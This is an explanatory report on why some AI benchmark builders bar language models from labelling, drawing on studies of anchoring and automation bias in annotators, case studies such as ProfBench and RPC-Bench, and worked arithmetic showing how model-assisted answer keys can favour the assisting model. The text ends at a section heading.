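# Human benchmark labels made without language-model help: reasons, effects on validity, and costs

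## How benchmark labels are made and where a model can enter

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which researchers compare AI models. A model's score is the share of items it gets right, sometimes weighted. Scoring requires a gold label for each item, which is the answer the benchmark treats as correct. For a multiple-choice question, the gold label is a letter. For an open question, it may be a reference answer several paragraphs long or a list of points that a good answer has to cover. The people whom a benchmark's builders pay or ask to supply these labels are called annotators. They range from students on an hourly wage to physicians and lawyers.

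Most current benchmarks test large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. These models can now do much of an annotator's work, so some benchmark builders let a model draft labels and have people check them. Others forbid their annotators to use a language model at all.

The disagreement is about validity, the degree to which a benchmark score measures what it is said to measure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an audit of 56 medical benchmarks, takes the idea from a 1955 paper on psychological testing by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Its example is a test described as measuring "clinical reasoning" that may instead measure exam technique. Incorrect gold labels reduce validity because a model loses points for correct answers. Labels that follow a model's opinion also reduce validity, but less visibly, because the score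 then partly measures agreement with that model.

### From a draft to a score

An imaginary true-or-false item about a research paper might read, "The method needs no labelled data." Someone drafts the claim from the paper. Two annotators then read the paper and mark the claim true or false without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer usually becomes the label. If they disagree, a third person decides, the two annotators talk it through, or a larger group votes. A reviewer may also throw the item out because the paper doesn't settle the question. The final label goes into the answer key, and a model that gives the same answer gets the point.

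Along with the labels, researchers usually report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators gave the same label, corrected for chance. A common statistic is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 90% of true-or-false items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8.

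An answer key is not enough for open-ended items, so many recent benchmarks use a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, add that the criteria should be explicit and separately checkable. Criteria are often weighted. For example, if a rubric has one critical criterion worth 4 points, one major criterion worth 3 and one minor criterion worth 2, an answer that meets all but the major one scores 6 out of 9, or 67%. The grader is now usually an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, but whoever wrote the criteria has already decided what a good answer is, and the judge only applies them.

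### The points of entry

A model can take part at almost any of these steps:

- Writing the item. The model turns a source text into a question, or rewords a person's draft.
- Proposing the label. Annotators see the model's answer and accept or change it. This is pre-labelling, the model is the assisting model, and what comes out is an assisted label. An unaided label is one that a person gives without seeing or asking for any model output about the item's correct label.
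- Drafting the reference answer or rubric. In one arrangement that the rubric survey describes, a model drafts the criteria, experts refine them once, and an LLM judge then applies them at scale.
- Explaining the item. The model summarises a long contract or defines a technical term. It proposes no label, but the annotator now reads the item partly through its account.
- Checking the finished label. The model flags labels that look wrong or badly formed, and a person decides whether to reopen them.
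- Choosing the items. The model discards candidates before anyone reads them, or picks out the difficult ones. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, ranked their 1,100 items by the average score of the models they tested and made the harder half a separate subset.

These forms of assistance differ widely in how much they reveal to the annotator. A program that checks the format of a finished criterion reveals nothing about the right answer, while pre-labelling shows the annotator the model's full answer. When a model selects the items, it influences the benchmark even if annotators label every item without help.

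It also matters whether the organiser or an annotator introduces the model. When the organiser builds it into the labelling tool, every annotator gets help from the same known model, and the organiser can log each suggestion and count how often people changed it. When an annotator pastes an item into a chatbot in another browser tab, there is no such record, so the organiser can't tell afterwards which items were affected, or whether the annotator weighed the chatbot's answer or copied it. A dataset meant to be labelled without model help can therefore still contain some assisted labels. Rules against model use are aimed mainly at this private help, since an organiser who doesn't want pre-labelling can leave it out of the tool.

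Five concerns lead benchmark makers to exclude language models from labelling. Annotators who see a suggested answer first may adopt labels they would not have chosen themselves, an effect called anchoring. Scores may be too high for models that resemble the assisting model, because that model helped to shape the answer key. Annotators who all start from the same suggestion may show less label variation, which is disagreement that reflects real ambiguity or differing views. Reference answers and rubrics drafted by a model may carry its style and reward answers written in that style. Sending test items to a hosted model may also cause leakage, in which the items or their answers enter the training data of models that will later face the test.

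### ProfBench: no model at any stage

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built at NVIDIA from 80 professional tasks, 20 each in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. A typical task is to write a multi-page report of the kind a senior person might request from a junior colleague. A one-sentence rule disallows LLMs "at any stage of the annotation process".

Thirty-eight annotators from eight countries wrote the tasks. A contractor recruited them, and each had to pass a test of subject knowledge and annotation work. Nobody could contribute more than five tasks, and each task took its annotator around 10 to 20 hours. The same annotator worked on a task from start to finish, and at least one reviewer had to approve each stage before the next could begin.

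Wang and colleagues give the history of one physics task, which shows how those hours were spent. The annotator submitted a problem about an atom with four long-lived states and one excited state. The reviewer found it mathematically precise but recommended major edits, including specifying the basis for the answer and what form of answer was acceptable. The annotator revised the problem, and the reviewer approved it. The reviewer then objected that several criteria in the rubric relied on definitions in earlier criteria, so a grader could not apply them on their own. The annotator rewrote them, and the reviewer approved the new versions. Across the benchmark, reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

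The annotator graded answers only after that. The contractor had three models (OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528) attempt each task, and the annotator marked every answer yes or no against each criterion, with a short justification. With roughly 2,450 criteria and three answers per task, this produced the 7,347 response-criterion pairs reported for the benchmark. Two more experts in the same field repeated the marking for 1,127 of these pairs, and agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two people) of 0.912.

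The annotators read a lot of model output to grade it, but under the protocol they read it only after the rubric was approved. This order matters because an expert who has just read three fluent answers may start to think an answer should contain whatever those three did.

In ProfBench, human-written criteria are the standard for models that write reports, and human yes-or-no marks are the gold labels for LLM judges. Wang and colleagues rank the judges by how well they reproduce the human marks and how evenly they treat the three answering models. The judge they picked this way, an open model from OpenAI, does the routine grading. ProfBench thus uses language models to write and grade reports, but not to make its standard.

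After the criteria were finished, the researchers also used a Qwen3 model from Alibaba to help describe them. The model suggested sub-categories for the criteria on reasoning and style, the team vetted the suggestions, and the model then sorted the criteria one by one. The results are used in a chart of what the benchmark covers and don't affect any model's score. In practice, then, the rule against using models at "any stage of the annotation process" applied to everything that determines a score, but not to describing the finished data.

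Annotators could, however, search the internet for supporting documents, so the rule depended at least in part on their following it.

### RPC-Bench: models draft, people revise

*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand research papers. Its raw material is the public exchange between peer reviewers and authors on OpenReview, a site where many computer science conferences publish their reviews. Reviewers ask why a method works or whether a comparison was fair, and the authors reply. The exchanges are authentic but long and tangled, and a general reply may answer several complaints.

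GPT-4o splits each exchange into pairs of one comment and one response. Two other models, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3, then rewrite each pair as a question with an answer or as a true-or-false claim, and assign it to one of nine categories. GLM-4-Plus also discards weak items, such as complaints about grammar, questions that depend on another paper, and replies in which the authors only promise a fix.

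Four human annotators, each with at least a master's degree, then worked on the drafts, two revising and two reviewing. They had first practised on ten papers until at least 95% of their conversions passed, and they could handle at most 80 items a day, at five to six minutes each. The reviewers sent faulty items back and checked that the final version of the paper contained the answer. This stage removed another 8.87% of the items. Kappa for the choice of category was 0.72 between annotators and 0.78 between reviewers. A model had assigned categories before any of them started, so these figures can't be compared directly with agreement between people who label from scratch.

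The models had limited influence on the gold labels for the open questions, because the substance of each answer comes from the paper's own authors, who knew their work better than any annotator could. The models decided which remarks became questions and how both question and answer were worded, and no annotator looked at what the filter discarded. For the true-or-false claims, about a quarter of the benchmark, the models probably had more influence, since turning an exchange into a claim also produces the first version of its label.

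Newer models from the same families as all three pipeline models were later tested on the benchmark. The GLM and DeepSeek models scored below models from Google and Anthropic on the open questions, so there is no obvious sign that the benchmark favours them. But without a set of items that people converted unaided, there is no way to tell whether the pipeline raised their scores.

The two projects seem to have used roughly similar amounts of labour. ProfBench's 80 tasks at 10 to 20 hours each come to 800 to 1,600 hours of annotator time, and RPC-Bench's 15,682 human-checked questions at five to six minutes each come to 1,300 to 1,600. The tasks are far too different for a fair comparison, but the figures show why builders who want thousands of items use a model. They also show why the wording of a claim matters, since Chen and colleagues call their question-answer pairs "human-verified",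 while Wang and colleagues call their rubrics "human-written".

### Models for training data, people for the test

RPC-Bench also has a training set of another 45,651 question-answer pairs, which were made by models. Because of the cost, annotators did not revise these pairs. People checked only the validation and test sets.

Researchers commonly use a model to label training data and people to label test data. This makes some sense, because a model in training can average out a fair number of bad labels, while a bad label in a test set directly affects the score. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict, from a language model's internal activations, whether the model would solve a maths problem. This required labelling the model's solutions as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o mini labelled the training and validation data. For the 1,000-item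 test sets, they hired master's students at 16 euros an hour to compare each solution with a reference answer.

The students and GPT-4o mini agreed on 90.9%, 94.8% and 93.4% of the items in three collections of problems. This agreement is good but may still not be good enough for a test set. On the collection with the best agreement, the two sources of labels differed on 5.2% of the items, which is more than the 2.9 percentage points by which the classifier beat a text-only baseline before the language model had written anything. For a second language model, Afzal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to label everything, including the test set, and they ask readers to treat those results with caution.

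### How common exclusion is

Nobody seems to have counted how often language models help make benchmark labels. The best place to look for a count would be *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which examined how papers at the main computational linguistics conferences report human evaluation of long generated texts. Its team read 284 papers in full and checked each for 20 details that another team would need to repeat the study. The median paper reported seven. About half included the annotators' guidelines, 29% mentioned payment, and 22% described any procedure for ensuring annotation quality. Around 30% reported how disagreements were resolved, most often by majority vote.

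Their full questionnaire has 37 questions, and none asks whether annotators had a model's help or worked under a ban. The audit therefore yields no rate for either. It does make it hard to be optimistic about disclosure, because authors who leave out the instructions they gave are unlikely to be more forthcoming about chatbots. (The papers in the sample evaluate model output and mostly don't build benchmarks, so the inference is loose.)

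The medical audit's eleven criteria on dataset construction include whether builders validated any synthetic data and whether experts reviewed the data. Chen and colleagues found no clear data audit or expert review in 55% of the 56 benchmarks, and 88% did nothing about contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. Their own scores are assisted labels, because a language model scored each benchmark first and three researchers then reviewed and adjusted its scores.

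Second-hand descriptions don't reliably show whether models were used either. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues say that the criteria of both PRBench and ProfBench come from experts "without LLM assistance". The ProfBench paper supports this, but the PRBench paper confirms only that the criteria come from experts. In it, Akyürek and colleagues report that 182 professionals wrote the questions and the 19,356 criteria, that a second expert reviewed and edited each task, and that independent experts later endorsed 93.9% of the criteria, but they don't mention a ban on models.

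In about 30% of Akyürek and colleagues' tasks, the expert developed the question in a conversation with an open model, over as many as ten turns, and then wrote the rubric. In one published sample, a finance specialist asks how a bank can keep its liquidity above the legal minimum during a market shock, and the model replies with a whole framework before the specialist writes the criteria. An automated check also tested whether criteria met the project's rules on form, but Akyürek and colleagues don't say whether a language model ran it. None of this means that a model wrote any of the criteria. But the experts who conversed with a model had read its answers to much the same question before they wrote their rubrics, whereas ProfBench's annotators had an approved rubric before they graded any answers.

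## What annotators do when they see a suggested label

Whether it matters that an expert has read a model's answer depends on how people respond to suggestions. Psychologists studied this long before language models existed. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, in which people adjust away from the first answer they are given when they have reason to, but tend to adjust too little.

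Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with less checking than it needs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors who used decision-support software. Anchoring, by contrast, can affect even an annotator who checks each item carefully, because every reading starts from the suggestion. Both can lead to the same label, but they need different remedies. Paying annotators for accuracy might correct carelessness, but it would do little for someone who now sincerely reads an ambiguous sentence the way the model did.

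Automation bias can also make people miss things. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 article, distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. In labelling, the second error occurs when a model leaves a person's name unmarked and the annotator misses it too. Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, cite earlier work by Fort and others that reported this bias in the marking of names.

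### Checking someone else's coding

Survey organisations had the same problem with suggestions that came from people. Their staff turn written answers into codes, for example a job description into an occupation number, and a second person checks the result. In dependent verification, the checker looks for errors in the first coder's result, while in independent verification the checker works without seeing it. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments in which dependent checkers missed at least half of the coding errors. In a related task, people who checked a list of dwellings added only 81% of the housing units missing from it. Independent verification reduces this problem, but it costs more, is harder to run and has errors of its own.

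Pre-labelling is dependent verification with a model as the first coder. The revision stage of RPC-Bench, whose annotators corrected questions and claims that models had drafted, has the same structure. Since people had made the errors that the survey checkers missed, trust in machines can't be the whole explanation. Lyberg and colleagues drew up four principles to account for it, which Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, later applied to AI suggestions:

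- People try to save mental effort, and accepting a suggestion usually takes the least.
- They decide by rules of thumb, for instance by trusting a source whose first few answers looked right, and don't weigh each case afresh.
- Liking a source, or feeling that it is competent, can override reasoning about the item itself.
- They expect a system to follow some logic, so they assume that a strange suggestion has a reason behind it.

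Suppose an annotator sees C correct suggestions and I incorrect ones. The annotator keeps I_U of the incorrect suggestions and rejects C_O of the correct ones. The undercorrection rate is then I_U / I, and the overcorrection rate is C_O / C. Accuracy is the share of all suggestions that the annotator correctly keeps or rejects, which is (C − C_O + I − I_U) / (C + I).

For example, if a model is right on 90 items out of 100, and an annotator accepts 5 of the 10 wrong suggestions and rejects 9 of the 90 right ones, undercorrection is 50%, overcorrection is 10% and accuracy is 86%. Accepting every suggestion unread would have given 90% accuracy. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether annotators are checking the suggestions. When the model is good, an annotator who checks carefully but makes mistakes can leave more wrong labels than one who accepts everything.

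### When several answers are defensible

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested pre-labelling on a task with no single right answer. They took 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York about community resources and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic, and another 200 from conversations in Boston about problems in marginalised communities. Each set had a codebook, a list of themes to look for. The New York codebook has 20 themes, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Not wanting to get the virus". Annotators could apply several themes to a quote or none.

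Five crowdworkers labelled each quote, and the crowd's label included every theme that at least three of them chose. Each annotator worked under only one condition. The control group saw no suggestions. The others saw labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three forms: a list headed "Suggested tags:", the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI:", or answers already highlighted on the form. Schroeder and colleagues ran all of these on the New York quotes. They then repeated the "Suggested tags:" list with labels from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and again with GPT-4 on the Boston quotes.

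The control group had never seen GPT-4's labels, and its majority chose 40% of them. Among annotators who had seen them, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on the form. The gap stayed wide when Schroeder and colleagues demanded more agreement before counting a label:

| Annotators who had to choose the label | GPT-4 labels chosen, no suggestions shown | GPT-4 labels chosen, suggestions shown | Llama labels chosen, suggestions shown |
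|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

A majority vote doesn't remove this effect and can enlarge it. Suppose, as a simplification, that five annotators decide independently and each accepts a given label with the same probability. If that probability is 45%, a majority accepts the label 41% of the time. If suggestions raise it to 70%, a majority accepts the label 84% of the time. A 25-point increase in each annotator's acceptance rate thus becomes a 43-point increase for the gold label. Voting removes errors that annotators make separately, but here all five see the same suggestion.

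Schroeder and colleagues used F1 to measure how this affects a model's score. F1 is a common statistic for tasks in which an item can have several labels. It combines precision P, the share of the model's labels that are in the answer key, with recall R, the share of the key's labels that the model proposed: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If the key has 12 labels and a model proposes 10, of which 6 are correct, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.55.

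GPT-4's average F1 was .47 when scored against the unaided crowd's labels and .79 when scored against the labels of annotators who had seen its list. Llama's rose from .44 to .79 when scored against labels made with its own help. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, and only the reference labels changed. The effect varied a lot by theme. GPT-4's score rose from .20 to .76 on "Health Education & Support" but stayed at .81 on "Discussion of post-pandemic future", where it already agreed with people. The two models also agreed with each other (.62) more than either agreed with the unaided crowd.

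The suggestions would also have changed the findings about New Yorkers. A majority of unaided annotators found "Basing decisions on data" in 4 quotes, which made it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. When annotators could see GPT-4's list, a majority found it in 19 quotes, and it tied for second most common.

The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse. An annotator can easily overlook one theme out of 20, and a list of suggestions can remind them of it. When Schroeder and colleagues had 15 to 20 people label the same quotes unaided, agreement was only low to medium, so the control labels aren't a firm standard either, and no panel of experts judged which set was better. But reminders don't easily explain why annotators who saw highlighted answers, which contained the same information as the lists, unanimously agreed with GPT-4 most often (on 38% of its labels). Whatever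 the explanation, labels that GPT-4 suggested are a poor answer key for a benchmark meant to test GPT-4.

Annotators who saw suggestions on the New York quotes reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task. They did no better or worse on test questions with near-unanimous answers, which people failed 11.6% of the time overall. The groups with suggestions averaged between 66 and 91 seconds per quote, compared with 54 seconds without them. But they also had to rate the suggestions for each quote, which may account for some or all of the extra time, so we can't tell from this experiment whether pre-labelling saves time.

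Schroeder and colleagues report 410 annotators in the preprint but 350 in the abstract published with the conference proceedings. Seven groups of 50 people, with each person labelling 20 quotes, would make 350 annotators and the roughly 7,000 annotations reported in both versions. The figure of 410 may therefore include replacements or people who took part in preliminary work.

### When there is one right answer

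Beck and colleagues chose a task with objective answers, which experts had already established. They had 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. An annotator might read that a company's 2020 Scope 3 emissions were 533 "according to the AI", and had to mark this as correct or incorrect. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other emissions along its supply chain.

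The researchers, not an AI, wrote the suggestions in this experiment so that they could decide which were wrong and in what way. They modelled the errors on ones that language models had made with the same kind of table. Each annotator saw ten tables. The suggestions for the first three were either all correct or all incorrect, to test whether a first impression lasts. Only the other seven tables counted towards the results, and four of their suggestions were wrong. Half of the annotators had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. Half were offered a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 in pay, if they were among the most accurate tenth.

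People caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of typing errors, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of errors in which the number came from a table cell for the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors in which the number didn't meet the definition of the quantity, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

That last figure is the most worrying one for benchmarks, because expert-level items tend to depend on definitions, and a wrong but plausible label is harder to spot than a wrong digit. But it doesn't measure anchoring, because Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, and people who don't understand a definition may well get those items wrong unaided. For example, only 21% of annotators accepted one correct suggestion, which they could recognise as correct only if they knew the difference between two ways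 of accounting for purchased electricity.

Annotators who had to type a value made fewer corrections and left more wrong suggestions in place, as the first principle predicts. But their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, because they were also less likely to reject right suggestions. Of the seven suggestions that counted, three were right and four were wrong, so if undercorrection of wrong suggestions rises by a points and overcorrection of right ones falls by b points, accuracy changes by (3b − 4a) / 7. For example, a 1-point rise in undercorrection and a 6-point fall in overcorrection would raise accuracy by 2 points. In a regression that controlled for annotators' demographics, attitudes and speed, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but annotators who had to type still made fewer corrections.

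The effort of correcting a label affected the kind of errors that remained much more than the number. When annotators had to type their corrections, more of the remaining errors were wrong suggestions they had accepted. In a benchmark labeled with a model's help, those would be the model's errors.

Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than their demographics. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a six-question survey about AI and automation. The half who liked AI less rejected more suggestions, including more correct ones, but were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors. Participants who hadn't taken the survey behaved much like those who favoured AI. Attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so another trait could explain the difference. Still, Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do, and may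 therefore miss errors when they check their own systems.

Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a meaningful effect. If carelessness were the main cause of undercorrection, the bonus should have helped, so the null result is evidence against that explanation. The evidence is weak because the bonus was small and nine in ten people knew, or could have guessed, that they wouldn't get it. The paper, by Beck and colleagues, appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, and these conclusions are still in the published abstract.

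### Whether expertise protects annotators

Most of this evidence comes from crowdworkers, but specialists label many recent benchmarks. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) studied four policy experts who analysed interviews about AI policy in India. In one stage, each expert assigned topics from a list of 20 to the paragraphs of two transcripts, one without help and one with GPT-4's choices already marked. The average kappa between the experts and GPT-4 was 0.44 on the unaided transcripts and 0.72 on the assisted ones. The experts also worked through 225 words a minute with help and 96 without it.

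The four experts varied widely around these averages. One expert's kappa with GPT-4 rose from 0.29 to 0.84, while another's rose only from 0.60 to 0.62. The speed figures leave out one expert who was interrupted, and the other three gained 18%, 133% and 280%. The largest gain in speed went to the expert whose kappa hardly changed, which is not what one would expect if people save time simply by agreeing. But each expert read a different transcript in each condition, so a difference between transcripts could easily be mistaken for an effect of the suggestions. The results show that experts can shift towards a model, but four people and four documents are too few to establish how far a typical expert will.

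An earlier stage of the same experiment is more like writing a rubric, since the experts had to draw up the list of topics. The two who saw GPT-4's list spent most of their effort merging and deleting its topics, and finished with 12. The two who worked without it finished with 27. After discussion, all four settled on 20 topics, 5 of which were missing from GPT-4's list. Those 5 came up in few paragraphs, but according to the note-takers, the experts adamantly defended one of them, the topic of policing and surveillance.

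Fort and Sagot studied a much simpler task with much simpler software. Two annotators marked each word in English newspaper sentences as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. They labeled 50 sentences unaided, then later labeled the same sentences again, 25 with suggestions from a program that was right on 96.4% of words and 25 with suggestions from one that was right on 81.6%. The weaker annotator's accuracy rose from 94.1% to 97.1% with the better program and from 94.6% to 95.2% with the worse one. The stronger annotator's accuracy barely changed with the better program (98.4% to 98.2%) but fell from 98.1% to 95.8% with the worse one. The errors were so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to a lapse in concentration.

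The stronger annotator's mistakes also changed from scattered to clustered. With the good program's help, they fell mostly where the program went wrong, mainly in marking past participles as adjectives. This matters more for a benchmark than the small changes in accuracy, because scattered mistakes lower every model's score by roughly the same amount, while systematic ones favour any model that makes the same mistakes. However, each half of the test had little more than 500 words, so the stronger annotator's fall of 2.3 points amounts to about a dozen words. Both annotators had also seen the sentences before.

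Larger tests of whether expertise helps come from medicine, though they involve diagnoses rather than benchmark labels. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and, less steeply, from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

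A 2026 simulation with language-model estimates of breast cancer risk, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also estimated that more highly trained residents had about a tenth the odds of making this kind of error (odds ratio 0.09). The size of the effect is very uncertain because the
simulation included only 20 residents and used written case descriptions, not images.

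A clinical trial published in 2026, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, provides evidence on the other side. A chatbot assisted some consultations and not others, and the researchers could tell the two groups' physician notes apart hardly better than chance. They also found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. One plausible reason is that physicians then talk to and examine the patient, which gives them evidence that didn't pass through the chatbot. Annotators are in a similar position if they have the document open and time to read it, but not if they mostly read the suggestion.

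### Warnings, explanations and changes to the interface

Telling people that a suggestion comes from an AI seems to make little difference. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, annotators rated the suggestions about the same when they were marked "from AI", and the majority still chose more than 80% of GPT-4's labels. But the experiment didn't test a warning that many of the suggestions might be wrong. Fort and Sagot recommend telling annotators which errors a program tends to make. This advice is more useful because it tells annotators where to look, but Fort and Sagot didn't test it.

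Explanations do not reliably reduce overreliance on AI suggestions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. It also cites work showing that explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. This fits with Beck and colleagues' finding on error types. An explanation that points to the right row of a table is quick to check, but people may find it easier to believe a fluent paragraph on why a legal argument succeeds than to check it.

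A stronger measure is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance, for instance by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose. According to *AI Watchdog*, such steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But it also describes an experiment on psychiatric violence risk, with 373 participants, in which three different forcing steps failed to reduce the bias. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing steps may have made automation bias worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites an earlier finding that users often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome, which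 matters when an annotator has hundreds of items to label.

Several recent annotation projects have built some protection into their tools:

- In *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), reviewers see a model's label but have to select one from the full set of options. They can't just click to approve.
- The *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) design shows people two conflicting outputs, so that there is no single suggestion to accept.
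- For *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), a person settles disagreements between a human label and a model's label without knowing which is which, and sees them in random order.
- *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, had annotators submit their labels first. The labels were then final, and only afterwards did the annotators see the automatic ones. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) also holds back the model's output until after the first judgement.

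These measures protect the label to different degrees. Making annotators choose from a menu stops them from accepting a suggestion with one click, but they still see the suggestion, so the menu reduces carelessness more than anchoring. Showing two conflicting outputs encourages annotators to compare them, but can still steer them away from an answer that neither model gave. Only a label locked before the annotator sees the suggestion is certain to be free of its influence. After seeing the automatic labels in *RITE*, annotators agreed with 84% of the verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded and 89% of those on whether it had noticed an error. The automatic labels and their rationales may have influenced those percentages, but they couldn't have influenced the locked labels.

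Beck and colleagues propose having some annotators judge whether a suggestion is right and others supply the correct value. Annotators who reject a suggestion would then not have the extra work of correcting it. Schroeder and colleagues propose showing annotators the model's confidence or several alternative labels. Neither group tested its proposal.

One small comparison suggests that seeing a model's labels can have little influence on annotators. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first corrected a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts, then labelled without seeing the model's answers. Agreement dropped only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The researchers therefore went back to showing the labels for another 160 texts. Their choice is understandable, but a comparison with two annotators making intuitive judgements can't rule out a shift as large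 as the one Schroeder and colleagues measured.

### Better models

Almost all the direct evidence on annotators comes from studies of older systems. Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, Choi and colleagues used an early 2024 version of GPT-4, and Fort and Sagot used programs that predate such language models. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned annotators to work with or without a leading 2026 model. This year's medical studies are more recent, but they test other kinds of decisions.

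A better model makes fewer wrong suggestions. If 10 suggestions in 100 are wrong and annotators leave half of them in place, 5 bad labels remain. If only 2 are wrong, the same rate leaves 1. But annotators may miss a larger share of the errors when the model is better. Both of Fort and Sagot's annotators felt that they concentrated less when they had suggestions, which Fort and Sagot attributed to the good quality of the programs' output. The errors that a strong model still makes are also less likely to be wrong digits and more likely to be matters of definition or judgement, which people caught least in Beck and colleagues' experiment. If annotators came to miss 90% of the wrong suggestions, 1.8 bad labels in 100 would remain in the answer key, which is still far fewer than 5, but annotators would be correcting only a tenth of the model's errors.

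## How assisted labels change the scores and ranking of models

People use benchmarks mainly to compare models. An answer key with few wrong labels can still produce a wrong ranking, because systematic mistakes in the key favour models that make the same mistakes.

### A more accurate answer key with a worse ranking

Suppose every item has a yes-or-no answer, so that an annotator who rejects a suggestion necessarily gives the other answer. The assisting model, A, is right on a share a of the items. As before, the undercorrection rate u is the share of its wrong suggestions that annotators keep, and the overcorrection rate o is the share of its right ones that they reject. The share of correct labels is then:

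label accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)(1 − u)

A gets a point whenever the annotator keeps its suggestion, right or wrong:

A's score = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)u

Suppose, for illustration, that A is right 80% of the time, and that annotators keep 40% of its wrong suggestions and reject 5% of its right ones. The labels are then 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 88% accurate. A's score against these labels is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 84%, four points above its true accuracy.

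Another model, B, is right 84% of the time, and its errors are independent of A's. B gets a point when it and the label are both right or both wrong, so it scores 0.84 × 0.88 + 0.16 × 0.12 = 76%. This is eight points lower than A's score, although B is more accurate.

Suppose instead that annotators work unaided and are right only 85% of the time, and that their errors are independent of both models' errors. By the same arithmetic, A scores 71% and B scores 74%. The unaided labels contain more mistakes than the assisted ones, but they rank the two models correctly.

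Other models can benefit from A's help as well. Let C be right 80% of the time and share half of A's errors, and let D be equally accurate but err independently of A:

| Model | True accuracy | Score on assisted labels (88% correct) | Score on unaided labels (85% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the assisting model | 80% | 84% | 71% |
| B, errors independent of A's | 84% | 76% | 74% |
| C, shares half of A's errors | 80% | 77% | 71% |
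| D, errors independent of A's | 80% | 73% | 71% |

On the assisted labels, C scores four points higher than D, although the two are equally good. C also scores slightly higher than B, which is a better model, so removing A from the leaderboard would leave B ranked below C.

One formula covers all eight scores. Let m be a model's true accuracy, L the accuracy of the labels, and J the share of items on which the model and the label are both wrong. They are both right on a share m + L − 1 + J of the items, and on yes-or-no items they also agree whenever both are wrong, so:

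score = m + L − 1 + 2J

L is the same for every model, so it can't affect their order. A weaker model ranks above a stronger one when it shares more errors with the assisted labels, by more than half the true gap between the two models. A and B are 4 points apart, so a difference of more than 2 points in shared errors reverses their order. In the example, A and the labels are both wrong on 8% of the items, and B and the labels on 1.9%, a difference of 6.1 points.

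B would have to be right almost 95% of the time to match A's score. If annotators kept half of A's errors, even a perfect model could only tie with A, because the two formulas above give the same result when u is 50%. That rate is plausible for difficult items. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people let through 69% of the wrong figures that didn't meet the definition of the quantity.

The same distinction appears in measurement theory, where random errors reduce a measurement's reliability and systematic errors reduce its validity (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*). The random errors in the unaided labels shrink the gap between A and B from 4 points to 2.8, so a benchmark would need about twice as many items to detect it. A builder can solve that problem by paying for more items. With assisted labels, more items would leave the systematic errors in place and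 only make people more confident that A is better than B.

### How often models make the same mistakes

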